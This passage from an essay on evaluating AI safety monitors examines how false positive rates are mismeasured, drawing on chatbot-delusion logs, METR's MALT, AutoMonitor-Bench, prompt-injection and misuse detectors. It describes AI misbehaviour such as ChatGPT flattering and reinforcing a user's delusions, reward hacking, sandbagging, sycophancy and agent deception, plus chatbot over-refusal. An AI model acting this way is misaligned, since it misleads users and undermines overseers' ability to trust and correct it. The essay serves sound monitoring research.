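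Recall measured on these logs is also inflated. Moore and colleagues used their "delusional" codes to decide which logs showed no delusions, and excluded those logs. A user-level classifier built from the same codes will work well on the remaining logs, partly because the researchers had already removed the ones on which it would have failed. Even without this problem, catching 19 of 19 users would leave a 95% interval for recall of about 83% to 100%.

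A message-level FPR can't replace the missing user-level one. The chance of a false flag grows with the number of messages, as in a long session with Fable 5, but false flags aren't random. Moore and colleagues went through many rounds of revision to stop Gemini from confusing role-play with sincere statements, and their examples of non-matches include song lyrics about suicide. A songwriter might trigger dozens of false flags while most users trigger none. The share of harmless users who get at least one flag depends on how the errors cluster, and measuring that requires logs from harmless users.

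The message-level rate may not apply to other people's messages either. Gemini read each message together with the three before it, which in these logs were often part of a delusional exchange. That context could make an innocent message look worse, so the FPR among ordinary users could be lower. But ordinary users also write horror stories and discuss video games and philosophy. Some of these subjects may hardly appear in the 19 logs, and the FPR could be higher on them.

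Applying the user's label to every message leads to the opposite mistake. The 19 users showed delusional thinking in only 15.5% of their messages. If a tester labelled all their messages as positive, a perfect detector of delusional statements would seem to have a recall of about 15.5%, and a developer might try to raise that figure by making the detector flag ordinary messages too.

Prevalence also depends on whether you count users or messages. OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania is 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. A user-level classifier with an FPR of 1% would wrongly flag about 8 million others, and fewer than 7% of its flags would be correct even if it caught every real case.

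### A second use for the same logs

Later in 2026, Moore and colleagues turned the logs into a benchmark, *DelusionEval*, which replays parts of 18 of the users' conversations to newer models and has another model judge the replies. Automatic filters proposed stretches of up to 20 messages for each of 16 chatbot behaviours, and eight researchers kept those in which the original chatbot had clearly shown the behaviour, leaving 589 conversation histories. This selection removed most of the many mundane exchanges in the original logs.

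The selection affected the results. Delusional behaviours appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, at least 64% of which GPT-4o had written. When the researchers ran GPT-4o on the same histories again, it showed these behaviours in 50.3% of its replies. They write that they expected this drop because they had selected harmful conversations, though they also suggest that the original chatbots may have had instructions or memories that the replay lacked. Selection alone would cause some drop, because a reply chosen for being bad is usually worse than the next reply from the same model. The fact that every newer model also did better than the originals is therefore weak evidence of progress, and comparisons among the replayed models are fairer.

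Similarly, if a classifier tested on these histories resembles the filters that proposed them, its measured recall will be too high, because the set lacks the harmful exchanges that the filters missed. The judge also needs its own validation. Moore and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge but reported the 77.9% accuracy and the thresholds from the earlier study, in which Gemini 3 Flash did the scoring. Those figures don't establish how often GPT-5.1 wrongly flags a harmless reply.

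### Allan Brooks's conversation

The smallest test set containing only positives is a single positive case. In October 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published an analysis of over a million words of exchanges between Allan Brooks and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks, a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new form of mathematics. He also came to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He spent about three weeks in this state before another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him out of it, according to Fortune (2025).

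Adler ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers on part of the exchange. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published them in March 2025 for research on emotional well-being, without OpenAI committing to use them in practice. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Adler argued that if OpenAI had been using these tools, "the concerning signs were there" (quoted in Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*).

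The flags may well describe the messages correctly, since ChatGPT did keep agreeing with Brooks. But Adler's argument also requires that the flags would have made Brooks stand out among hundreds of millions of other users. The 85% rate in his conversation would stand out if the same classifier flagged 10% of ChatGPT's messages in ordinary conversations, but if it flagged 80%, a reviewer would have had no reason to open his. A high rate in ordinary use is plausible, because people often ask chatbots for things that call for agreement, and ChatGPT had a reputation for flattery that year.

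Running the classifiers on ordinary conversations would settle this. A tester could take several thousand 200-message stretches from long conversations with the same version of ChatGPT and measure the share in which more than 85% of the chatbot's messages are flagged for unwavering agreement. That share would be the false positive rate of a rule that alerts a reviewer whenever a stretch exceeds 85%. The most useful stretches would come from people who discussed mathematics at length and stayed well, because a classifier could otherwise distinguish Brooks's conversation from the rest by its subject. Measuring recall would still require more cases like his, since a rule that catches one known case might miss most others.

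Landymore's account of the analysis mentions no comparison of this kind, and researchers can't make one from the logs of 19 harmed users. OpenAI is best placed to do so because it has both the classifiers and the traffic. But Adler has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data with outside researchers, including borderline cases in which worrying patterns of use led to no reported harm. Some of those users would be the negatives missing from both studies.

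## Building benign transcripts that match the harmful ones

The most direct way to measure the false positive rate is to add benign transcripts from the same tasks and AI models as the positives, in the same format. Harm is then the main difference between the two groups, so a classifier that separates them is probably detecting harm. If the benign transcripts come from somewhere else, the classifier may only be telling the two sources apart.

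Testers can get matching benign transcripts in three ways. They can take harmless transcripts from the collection that supplied the positives (same-source controls). They can pair each harmful response with a harmless response to the same task. They can also find or write hard negatives, which are harmless transcripts that resemble harmful ones in topic, wording or form.

### When the format gives away the label

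In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited the test set of CASCADE, their prompt-injection detector. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker plants in text a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The test set has 5,000 texts, 1,521 of them benign. About two-thirds of the texts are inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate a call to a software tool, and the wrapper alone is enough to tell whether the text is malicious or benign.

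The two researchers compared CASCADE's verdicts on the same texts with and without a wrapper. Wrapping lowered the FPR from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised recall from 86.0% to 98.0%, an improvement that came entirely from the wrappers. Real attackers and ordinary users won't sort their texts into different wrappers, so an operator shouldn't expect the improved rates in use.

A tester can introduce this kind of difference by accident, for example by cleaning up only the positives.

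### Same-source controls in MALT

METR took precautions against this in MALT, its October 2025 collection of agent transcripts. MALT has 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. METR wanted to test how well classifiers detect behaviour that spoils an evaluation, mainly reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring or ignoring the task's rules, and sandbagging, where it does badly on purpose.

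| Group | Runs | Did a person review them? |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour without prompting | 171 | Yes |
| Misbehaviour on instruction | 1,505 | Yes |
| Benign | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

METR found most of the unprompted cases by looking for suspicious scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack". For the prompted cases, it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways. The model's written reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have revealed the label. METR had a second model remove these mentions and applied the same edit to the reasoning from every other run, so that signs of editing wouldn't distinguish the positives.

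METR needed the benign runs to choose a threshold its staff could cope with. During an evaluation, they have time to review about 5% of runs, so METR looked at recall with the FPR fixed at 5%. The best classifiers, all prompted language models, caught 87% of the reward-hacking runs and 78% of the sandbagging runs (METR's summary gives the range as 80% to 90%).

METR also had to decide what counts as benign. A run in which the model sandbags but doesn't reward hack is technically a negative for a reward-hacking classifier. METR left such runs out of its main results because it mostly wanted to tell misbehaviour from entirely clean work. When it included them, false positives rose, since the classifiers often mistook one kind of misbehaviour for the other. This confusion would distort a count of reward hacking based on the flags, but it hardly matters if the same person reviews both kinds of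 flag.

MALT's positive and benign runs are poorly matched in both source model and visible reasoning. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the prompted positives and none of the reviewed benign runs. Nearly half of the reward-hacking runs come from OpenAI's o3, which produced only one of the reviewed benign runs. More than half of the reward-hacking runs lack visible reasoning, compared with only two of the reviewed benign runs.

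A probe or filter trained on these runs could therefore do well by detecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's style or the missing reasoning. METR's prompted models were not trained on MALT, so they had less opportunity to learn such shortcuts, but their 5% FPR is still essentially a rate for two Claude models. METR could improve the match with fairly little effort by reviewing a few hundred of the 1,801 Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs in the presumed benign group, which would provide controls from the same model as the prompted positives.

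### What mislabelled transcripts do to the measured rate

METR reports its classifiers' results only on the reviewed runs, although the presumed benign group is eight times as large. It estimates that about 6% of the presumed benign runs (roughly 490) are mislabelled, which is higher than the 5% false positive rate it wanted to work with.

Let c be the share of a benign pool that is really positive. The classifier flags a fraction TPR of those transcripts and a fraction FPR of the rest, so

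flag rate of the pool = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR

This is the earlier formula for the flag rate, with c in place of prevalence. A tester who believes that the whole pool is benign will report this flag rate as the FPR. If all of MALT's 6% are positives, recall is 85% and the true FPR is 5%, the result is

0.06 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 0.051 + 0.047 = 0.098

The tester would report 9.8%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the supposed false positives would be correct flags.

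The measured rate exceeds the true rate by c × (TPR − FPR), so the overestimate is larger for better classifiers. The table shows four hypothetical classifiers on a pool with c = 6%.

| Recall | True FPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 9.8% |
| 40% | 5% | 7.1% |
| 85% | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 6.0% |

The first two classifiers perform equally well on benign transcripts, but the second looks better because it misses more of the hidden positives. The perfect classifier in the last row appears to flag 6% of benign transcripts and looks slightly worse than the one above it.

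Contamination also distorts thresholds. Suppose METR had set a threshold at which a classifier flags 5% of the presumed benign runs. If the classifier still caught 80% of the hidden positives at that threshold, the ones it caught would make up 4.8% of the pool, so the true FPR would be only about 0.2%. METR would then have reported recall at a much stricter threshold than its staff needed, and the classifier would have looked worse than it was.

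The tester can rearrange the formula to solve for the FPR, but the answer depends heavily on c. With a flag rate of 9.8% and recall of 85%, the estimated FPR is 6.7% if c is 4%, and 3.3% if c is 8%. The relevant recall is recall on the hidden positives, which is also uncertain. METR's searches missed these runs, so they are probably subtler than the known positives. If the classifier caught only half of them, the measured FPR would fall from 9.8% to 7.7%. Some of the 6% may also show a different kind of misbehaviour from the one the classifier is meant to detect.

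A better solution is to have people read the flagged runs in the pool. In the example, the classifier flags about 806 of the 8,229 runs, and reviewers would find that about 420 of these are positive and 387 benign. The tester could then remove the 420 positives from the pool and recalculate the FPR as about 5%. About 74 unflagged positives would remain in the denominator, where they make almost no difference. Reviewers should also read some unflagged runs, without knowing which runs were flagged, because they may be inclined to agree with the classifier if they know.

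METR at least has an estimate of c. For CASCADE's test set, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş took each label from the source collection or template, and nobody annotated the texts independently. Nearly half of the 5,000 records have at least one exact duplicate in the set, so one wrong label could count several times.

### Paired counterparts in AutoMonitor-Bench

Benign transcripts from the same source as the harmful ones can still involve different tasks. If models cheat more on hard tasks, for example, a classifier could learn to flag any run on a hard task. Pairing each harmful transcript with a benign one on the same task removes this difference. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,505 harmful responses with benign counterparts in this way.

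They made the pairs in several ways. For harmful requests, they used replies that human annotators had compared, and took the labels from the annotators' preferences. For code, they reused a dataset that has a secure and an insecure program for each task. To produce specification gaming, a broader category that includes reward hacking, they added loopholes to tasks, such as a note that the checker would not verify whether references were real. Two experts had to agree that a response had exploited the loophole.

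To build pairs for sycophancy, in which a model defers to someone's mistaken view, Yang and colleagues added a misleading cue to exam questions, such as a user's statement that the answer is certainly D. In the preprint, the harmful response adopts the wrong answer, while the benign one gives the right answer despite the cue. Because both transcripts contain the cue, a classifier can't score well just by noticing it. The published version adds a check that the same model answers correctly without the cue, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as sycophancy.

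Yang and colleagues tested 22 fairly cheap models as classifiers. The models missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour, and those that missed less tended to flag more benign responses (the correlation between the two error rates was −0.54). The table ranks some of the models on each error rate, with 1 as the best.

| Model | Rank for fewest misses | Rank for lowest FPR |
|---|---|---|
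| GPT-5-Mini | 1 | 19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 3 | 21 |
| GLM-4.7 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 13 | 13 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22 | 8 |

A tester using only the harmful responses would have ranked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct third out of 22, but it has the second-highest false positive rate on the benign counterparts. These counterparts also show that strictness doesn't explain all the differences between models, since GLM-4.7 has lower false positive and false negative rates than Claude-3.5-Haiku.

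The same paper gives an example of apparent progress. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on question-and-answer examples of sycophancy and then tested it on all the categories.

| Test category | Recall before | Recall after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, code | 41% | 79% | 29% | 67% |
| Safety violations, questions | 83% | 98% | 51% | 93% |
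| Sycophancy, questions | 46% | 95% | 5% | 66% |
| Sycophancy, reasoning | 38% | 98% | 6% | 85% |
| Specification gaming, code | 51% | 93% | 35% | 89% |
| Specification gaming, questions | 67% | 99% | 11% | 64% |

The training had mostly taught the model to flag more responses, both harmful and benign. The gap between recall and the FPR shrank in five of the six categories and stayed at 12 points in the other. Tested on the harmful responses alone, the training would have appeared to work very well, even for kinds of misbehaviour that were not in the training data.

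Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues required the classifiers to quote evidence for each flag, the classifiers missed fewer safety violations, but their FPR in that category rose sharply. The researchers suggest that requiring evidence led the classifiers to overinterpret harmless text.

Pairs also help a tester work out what triggers a classifier. If it flags both responses to a task, the task itself is probably the cause. A classifier with 90% recall and a 40% FPR on 100 pairs must flag both responses in at least 30 of them, and a developer can start by reading those.

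This design can mislabel harmful replies as benign, because a preference between two replies is only relative. Annotators may have preferred the less harmful of two harmful replies, so some of the flags behind the untrained model's 51% FPR on safety questions may be correct. The design also covers only tasks for which someone could obtain both harmful and benign responses. For sycophancy, Yang and colleagues skipped a question if the models had not produced both within five attempts. The resulting FPR applies to situations where misbehaviour was a real possibility, unlike the routine requests that make up most traffic.

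### Hard negatives

Researchers studying chatbots' refusals encountered the single-class problem early, because a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark containing only harmful requests. XSTest (2024) and OR-Bench (2025) therefore include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench also includes toxic requests, so a chatbot can't score well by answering everything.

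Prompt injection detectors need their own hard negatives, because ordinary emails and documents contain words common in attacks. NotInject, released with the InjecGuard detector, consists of 339 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" and "cancel". Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, used it to test a simple word-based detector. After training on two collections of attacks and other texts, the detector flagged 65.2% of the NotInject texts. When they added NotInject examples to the training data, the FPR fell to 0.6%.

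The extra training lowered F1 only slightly on one of the attack collections, from 0.770 to 0.730. But the 0.6% comes from the same small collection that supplied the new training examples, so it probably overstates how well the detector would handle suspicious words elsewhere. A developer who trains on hard negatives needs a fresh set, preferably from another source, to measure the result. NotInject also contains no attacks, so recall has to be measured on another set.

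Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made a new set of hard negatives for *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They took ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and had a language model replace one or two words or phrases in each with violent or criminal-sounding ones. The new version had to make the same request in a similar length. The results include a request for "a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination" and one for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay.

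A second model compared each original with its rewrite without being told which was which. The researchers kept a pair only if this model judged that the request was unchanged, both versions were harmless, and the rewrite was more alarming. This left 236 "alarming benign" prompts. Without the limits on rewriting, the first model filled every request with violent words or changed what the request asked for. The researchers' only manual check was to read ten pairs, about two of which were weak, so the labels depend largely on the second model's judgement.

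Mishra and colleagues wanted to know whether classifiers that read a chatbot's activations catch more harmful prompts than the chatbot's own refusals do. They tested 15 chatbots on disguised harmful prompts and on two groups of hard negatives, the 236 alarming prompts and 300 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The median chatbot refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. To make the comparison fair, they set each threshold so that the classifier flagged as many harmless prompts as the chatbot refused.

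The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each of three classifiers caught, minus the percentage that the chatbots refused. Latent Guard and the linear probe read the chatbot's activations at the end of the user's request, while Llama Guard 3 is a separate model that reads the text.

| Harmless prompts that set the threshold | Latent Guard | Linear probe | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
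| Both groups (536) | −10.2 | −2.0 | +6.8 |
| Jailbreak style (300) | −13.8 | −7.9 | +6.4 |
| Alarming wording (236) | −2.2 | +47.1 | +3.1 |

How well the linear probe appears to perform depends heavily on the choice of hard negatives. It looks very good when the alarming prompts are the only hard negatives, but at the same threshold it flags 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the chatbots refuse 4% of them. One such prompt wraps a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science in a fictitious system upgrade.

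Much of this is due to the probe's training data, whose harmless examples included many requests from benchmarks such as OR-Bench and XSTest. The probe had therefore learned not to flag harmless requests for alarming words, but it had not learned to do the same for jailbreak wrappers. A tester should use several kinds of hard negative and report the FPR for each, since whatever lowered the rate on one kind may have raised it on another.

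### Benign prompts that are too easy

Critics say the benign prompts in BELLS, a benchmark for classifiers of user prompts, are too easy. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) describes the benchmark, which has 330 benign, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, plus thousands of jailbreak versions. The benign examples in the paper include "What should I do if I am bitten by a snake?" and a question about whether the chatbot likes going to the movies. Prompted language models tend to be overcautious, and can usually find some far-fetched way a request might do harm. The critics argue that questions this innocent won't trigger that tendency.

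A bad classifier can flag many benign prompts, even easy ones. In tests that Mariaccia and colleagues ran in early 2025, NVIDIA's NeMo flagged 18.9% of the benign prompts and Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 11.5%, while GPT-4 flagged 1.5%. The benchmark's overall score gives half its weight to the false positive rate and splits the rest between recall on direct harmful prompts and recall on jailbreaks. A classifier that flags everything therefore scores 0.5, but would score about 0.67 if the three rates had equal weight.

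The criticism is stronger for classifiers that did well. LLM Guard had an FPR of 0.0% on the benign prompts, but it flagged almost none of the harmful prompts unless they were in jailbreak form, so it appears to react mostly to the form. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the blog post that accompanies the paper, describes most of the specialised tools as flagging anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

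BELLS contains benign prompts in jailbreak form that could be used to measure false positives, but Mariaccia and colleagues exclude them and the borderline prompts from the score. They argue that a jailbreak makes the intention behind even a harmless request ambiguous, and that borderline requests have no clear right answer. Excluding both groups avoids disputed labels, but it also removes the prompts most likely to cause false alarms. Reporting the false positive rate on those prompts separately, with a note on how the testers labelled them, would be more useful than a single score.

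Another reason for caution about GPT-4's 1.5% is that GPT-4 did the initial labelling. People reviewed the ambiguous cases, but if GPT-4 labelled a harmless prompt as harmful and nobody corrected it, that prompt would be missing from the benign set, so the error would not count as a false positive. Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling may have given GPT-4 a slight advantage.

### Hard negatives and ordinary traffic

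Hard negatives can exaggerate the FPR. Few users talk about murdering synonyms, and a classifier that flags a third of such prompts might flag very little of what people normally write. No one should therefore quote an FPR on hard negatives as the expected rate in deployment.

However, the false positive rate on easy prompts doesn't predict the rate on hard ones. Mishra and colleagues also set thresholds so that each classifier flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, the share the median chatbot refuses. At that threshold, the linear probe caught most of the disguised harmful prompts that the chatbots had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the hard negatives. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of them, while the chatbots refused only 4.5%. A tester therefore can't use a standard factor to convert one rate into the other.

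If h is the share of benign traffic that resembles the hard negatives, the overall rate is

FPR = h × FPR on hard negatives + (1 − h) × FPR on ordinary transcripts

Suppose h, the share of benign traffic that is hard negatives, is 2%. If the probe's FPR is 35% on hard negatives and 1% on other benign traffic, its overall FPR would be about 1.7%, and hard negatives would account for roughly four in ten of its false positives. The chatbots' own refusals, with rates of 4.5% and 1%, would have an overall FPR of about 1.1%. If h were 10%, the overall FPR would be 4.4% for the probe and 1.4% for the refusals. Estimating h requires real traffic, because a benchmark can supply only the two rates.

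The value of h also varies between users. For users who send almost only hard negatives, like the scientists whose routine questions triggered Fable 5's safeguards, the probe's FPR would be closer to 35% than to the overall average.

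## Borrowing benign transcripts from other sources

Matched benign transcripts take a lot of work, because someone has to find or produce them and someone else has to read them. Many testers instead keep their harmful transcripts and take the benign ones from a public collection, such as WildChat (people's conversations with ChatGPT), LMSYS-Chat-1M (conversations with many different chatbots), Alpaca, or a set of maths or coding questions. A tester can download 10,000 benign prompts this way in minutes. However, the resulting FPR may not hold for any other collection, and a classifier may do well on the test by recognising where a transcript came from.

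### Setting a threshold on a borrowed pool

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used the method in a typical way:

1. Collect the benign pool and clean it. Karne took the first user message from 10,000 WildChat conversations. He left out conversations marked as toxic, messages of more than 512 tokens (roughly, word fragments) or 3,072 characters, duplicates, and messages that matched the training data of the classifiers he trained himself.
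2. Run the classifier on the pool and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Decide what FPR is tolerable, say 1%, and put the threshold where 100 of the 10,000 benign prompts score above it.
4. Keep that threshold and measure recall on the harmful transcripts.

In symbols, if S(x) is the score of transcript x and α is the tolerable FPR, the tester chooses the threshold t so that

P(S(x) > t) = α for x drawn from the benign pool

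and then reports P(S(x) > t) for x drawn from the positives.

The method allows classifiers with different scoring scales to be compared, and it stops a classifier from winning by flagging everything. But in a result such as "65% recall at a 1% FPR", only the recall is measured. The tester chose the 1%, which is the false positive rate on the benign transcripts used to set the threshold.

The third step can go wrong if many scores are almost equal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that classifies text according to a written policy, gave so many scores near 1 that Karne's threshold lay within a hundred-millionth of 1. Numerical noise then determined some verdicts, so he ran the model three times and took the majority verdict. When he aimed for FPRs of 5% and 10%, the thresholds he could set flagged 4.0% and 7.2% of the pool.

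Recall can also change greatly with a small change in α. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, tests a probe for falsification that has an AUROC of 0.979. The probe catches 56.8% of the deceptive runs if the threshold allows false positives on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% if it allows 1%. Recall is measured over runs here and the FPR over turns, so the FPR for whole runs could be much higher, as with long sessions of Fable 5.

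### The rate changes with the pool

Karne repeated the procedure with prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, cleaned in the same way. The thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the LMSYS-Chat prompts, depending on the classifier. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS-Chat prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts. An operator who set a threshold on WildChat and expected 10,000 false positives from a million harmless prompts could therefore get 36,000 if those prompts resembled LMSYS-Chat.

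The choice of pool also affects recall, because a pool that attracts more flags requires a higher threshold. The next table shows how many of 344 harmful requests each classifier stopped. The requests were difficult cases that a chatbot had refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

| Classifier | Stopped, threshold from WildChat | Stopped, threshold from LMSYS-Chat |
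|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 182 (53%) | 74 (22%) |
| WildGuard | 167 (49%) | 86 (25%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 99 (29%) | 14 (4%) |
| Attention probe | 85 (25%) | 16 (5%) |
| Latent Guard | 83 (24%) | 61 (18%) |
| Linear probe | 74 (22%) | 18 (5%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23 (7%) | 14 (4%) |

All of these figures are recall "at a 1% FPR", but Qwen3Guard stops more than a quarter of the requests under one version of that standard and almost none under the other. The ranking also changes, with WildGuard overtaking gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard falling from third to joint last.

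The two pools differ in several ways that might explain this. English makes up 46% of the WildChat pool and 79% of the LMSYS-Chat pool, and 28% of the LMSYS-Chat prompts contain markers in place of personal information. The LMSYS-Chat pool may also contain more harmful requests that the toxicity filter missed. Some of the extra flags would then be correct, as with METR's presumed benign runs.

The filter can also cause the opposite error. It removes harmless prompts that look toxic, which are the ones a harm classifier is most likely to flag by mistake, so the remaining pool is easier than real traffic. This problem is worst when the filter resembles the classifier under test, as with GPT-4 and the labels in BELLS.

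### Averages over several pools

Mohammad and Bayazıt tested their small classifier, HERALD, on seven pools of benign prompts. HERALD uses a chatbot's activations, so they tested a version for each of four chatbots. They report that it wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts.

| Benign pool | Contents | FPR across the four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Everyday instructions | 2.9% to 6.1% |
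| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 2.1% to 2.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning problems | 0.4% to 0.6% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| MT-Bench | Test questions for chatbots | 0% to 1.2% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 0% |
| Codex | Programming tasks | 0% |
| Average of the seven | | 1.1% to 1.4% |

The average gives each pool the same weight, so the maths problems count for as much as the everyday instructions. Adding seven more sets of maths problems would roughly halve the average without any change to HERALD. Of the seven pools, Alpaca is probably the closest to what people ask a general chatbot, and it has the highest FPR.

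For a particular product, the useful average weights each pool by the share of traffic that resembles it. Suppose 70% of a product's benign traffic resembles Alpaca, 20% resembles programming tasks and 10% resembles exam questions. With the version of HERALD for Llama, whose FPRs on those pools are 5.3%, 0% and 0.4%, the overall FPR would be

0.7 × 5.3% + 0.2 × 0% + 0.1 × 0.4% = 3.75%

This is about three times the reported average for that version. The weights, like the share of hard negatives, have to come from real traffic.

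### A change of language

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, give a clear example of a false positive rate that doesn't transfer. They wanted to catch kinds of misbehaviour that were missing from the training data, so they combined a trained filter with a detector that measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations. The combined score is high if a conversation looks harmful or merely unfamiliar.

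They set the threshold to flag 1% of a pool of safe conversations. Adding the detector raised average recall on seven kinds of unfamiliar misbehaviour from 38.8% to 44.8%. They also machine-translated 500 safe conversations from the same source into Swahili, and the system flagged 98.4% of them. Little except the language had changed, so the content can't explain the jump from 1%.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data. The FPR on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. They take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false positives once they have checked that the conversations are benign. That seems right for Swahili, although 7.6% is still far above the intended 1%. But the fix depends on knowing which harmless conversations will look unfamiliar to the detector, and a developer who tested only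 on English would have no reason to add Swahili.

The trained filter by itself flagged none of the Swahili conversations, so its false positive rate on them was zero. But a filter that can't process Swahili might also flag nothing, however harmful the conversation. The benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't distinguish a filter that classifies Swahili correctly from one that never flags it.

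### Windows paths and Linux paths

This problem predates chatbots. In *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to find files containing such material from their paths alone (the file and folder names), so that investigators could scan a drive without opening every file. The training data contained about a million real paths from 55,312 storage systems, and the classifier had a recall of 94% on systems held back from training.

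The team also wanted to know how it would behave on harmless paths from elsewhere, because thousands of false positives could overwhelm investigators. They extracted about 32,000 Windows-format paths and 73,000 Linux-format paths from the text of public web pages.

| Threshold | FPR, Windows paths | FPR, Linux paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 24% |
| 0.85 | 0.5% | 2% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was eight times as high on Linux paths. This may be because most paths in the training data seem to have been in Windows format. Raising the threshold narrowed the gap, but the Linux rate was still four times as high.

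The paper's abstract gives only the lowest of the four rates, 0.5%, together with the 94% recall. Pereira and colleagues did not report recall at 0.85. They argue it should still be good because the classifier ranked paths well overall, with an AUROC of 0.99. This argument is weak because the probe in *AgentDecept* had a similar AUROC and lost most of its recall at a strict threshold.

Neither pool is a sample of the harmless files on the drives that investigators search. People wrote these paths on web pages, perhaps in tutorials or bug reports, whereas a drive is full of family photographs and files that software named automatically. Pereira and colleagues could at least see from having two pools that the rate was unstable, which they could not have seen from the Windows pool alone.

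### When the source gives away the label

Borrowed transcripts can also differ from the harmful ones in ways unrelated to harm, and a larger pool can't fix this. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful conversations, each at least 50 messages long, and borrows 100 harmless prompts of one message each. A classifier that flags anything longer than ten messages would have 100% recall, a 0% FPR and a perfect AUROC, even though it only measures length. In use, it would flag every long conversation and miss every short harmful one.

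Statisticians call this confounding. The label (harmful or benign) and the source always change together, so the test can't tell which of them the classifier responds to. Four measurements are possible in principle, and the tester has two:

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the positives (long conversations) | Measured: 100% flagged | No data |
| Source of the borrowed pool (single prompts) | No data | Measured: 0% flagged |

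The missing entries would be 0% flagged at the top right and 100% at the bottom left for a classifier that detects harm perfectly, and the reverse for the length rule. Both classifiers produce the same two measurements, so increasing the transcript counts from 100 to 100,000 wouldn't distinguish them.

A tester evaluating a classifier for delusional conversations would have roughly the test set in this example if they combined the chat logs of the 19 harmed users with Karne's WildChat pool. The chat logs average 82 messages per conversation, and the WildChat pool consists of single messages.

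A prompted language model that has never seen the data can't have learned the difference between the sources, but confounding can still inflate its results through the threshold. If the model tends to give longer conversations higher scores, perhaps because they contain more material that might be suspicious, a threshold set on single prompts will be too low for long conversations. Most harmful conversations will score above it, but so would most harmless conversations of the same length.

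Using Feng and colleagues' detector of unfamiliar conversations with the trained filter raised recall on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 64.7%, at a threshold set on ordinary safe conversations. Jailbreaks often look strange. Without harmless prompts that look equally strange, it's similarly unclear how much of the improvement comes from detecting strangeness rather than harm. The Swahili result suggests that much of it might come from detecting strangeness.

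### Chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so the groups collected them from wherever they could and took the negative examples from existing archives.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. Their positives came from an online collection of 408 images, many cropped from figures in scientific papers. Their negatives came from an archive of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. The networks they trained did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in a region of Spain.

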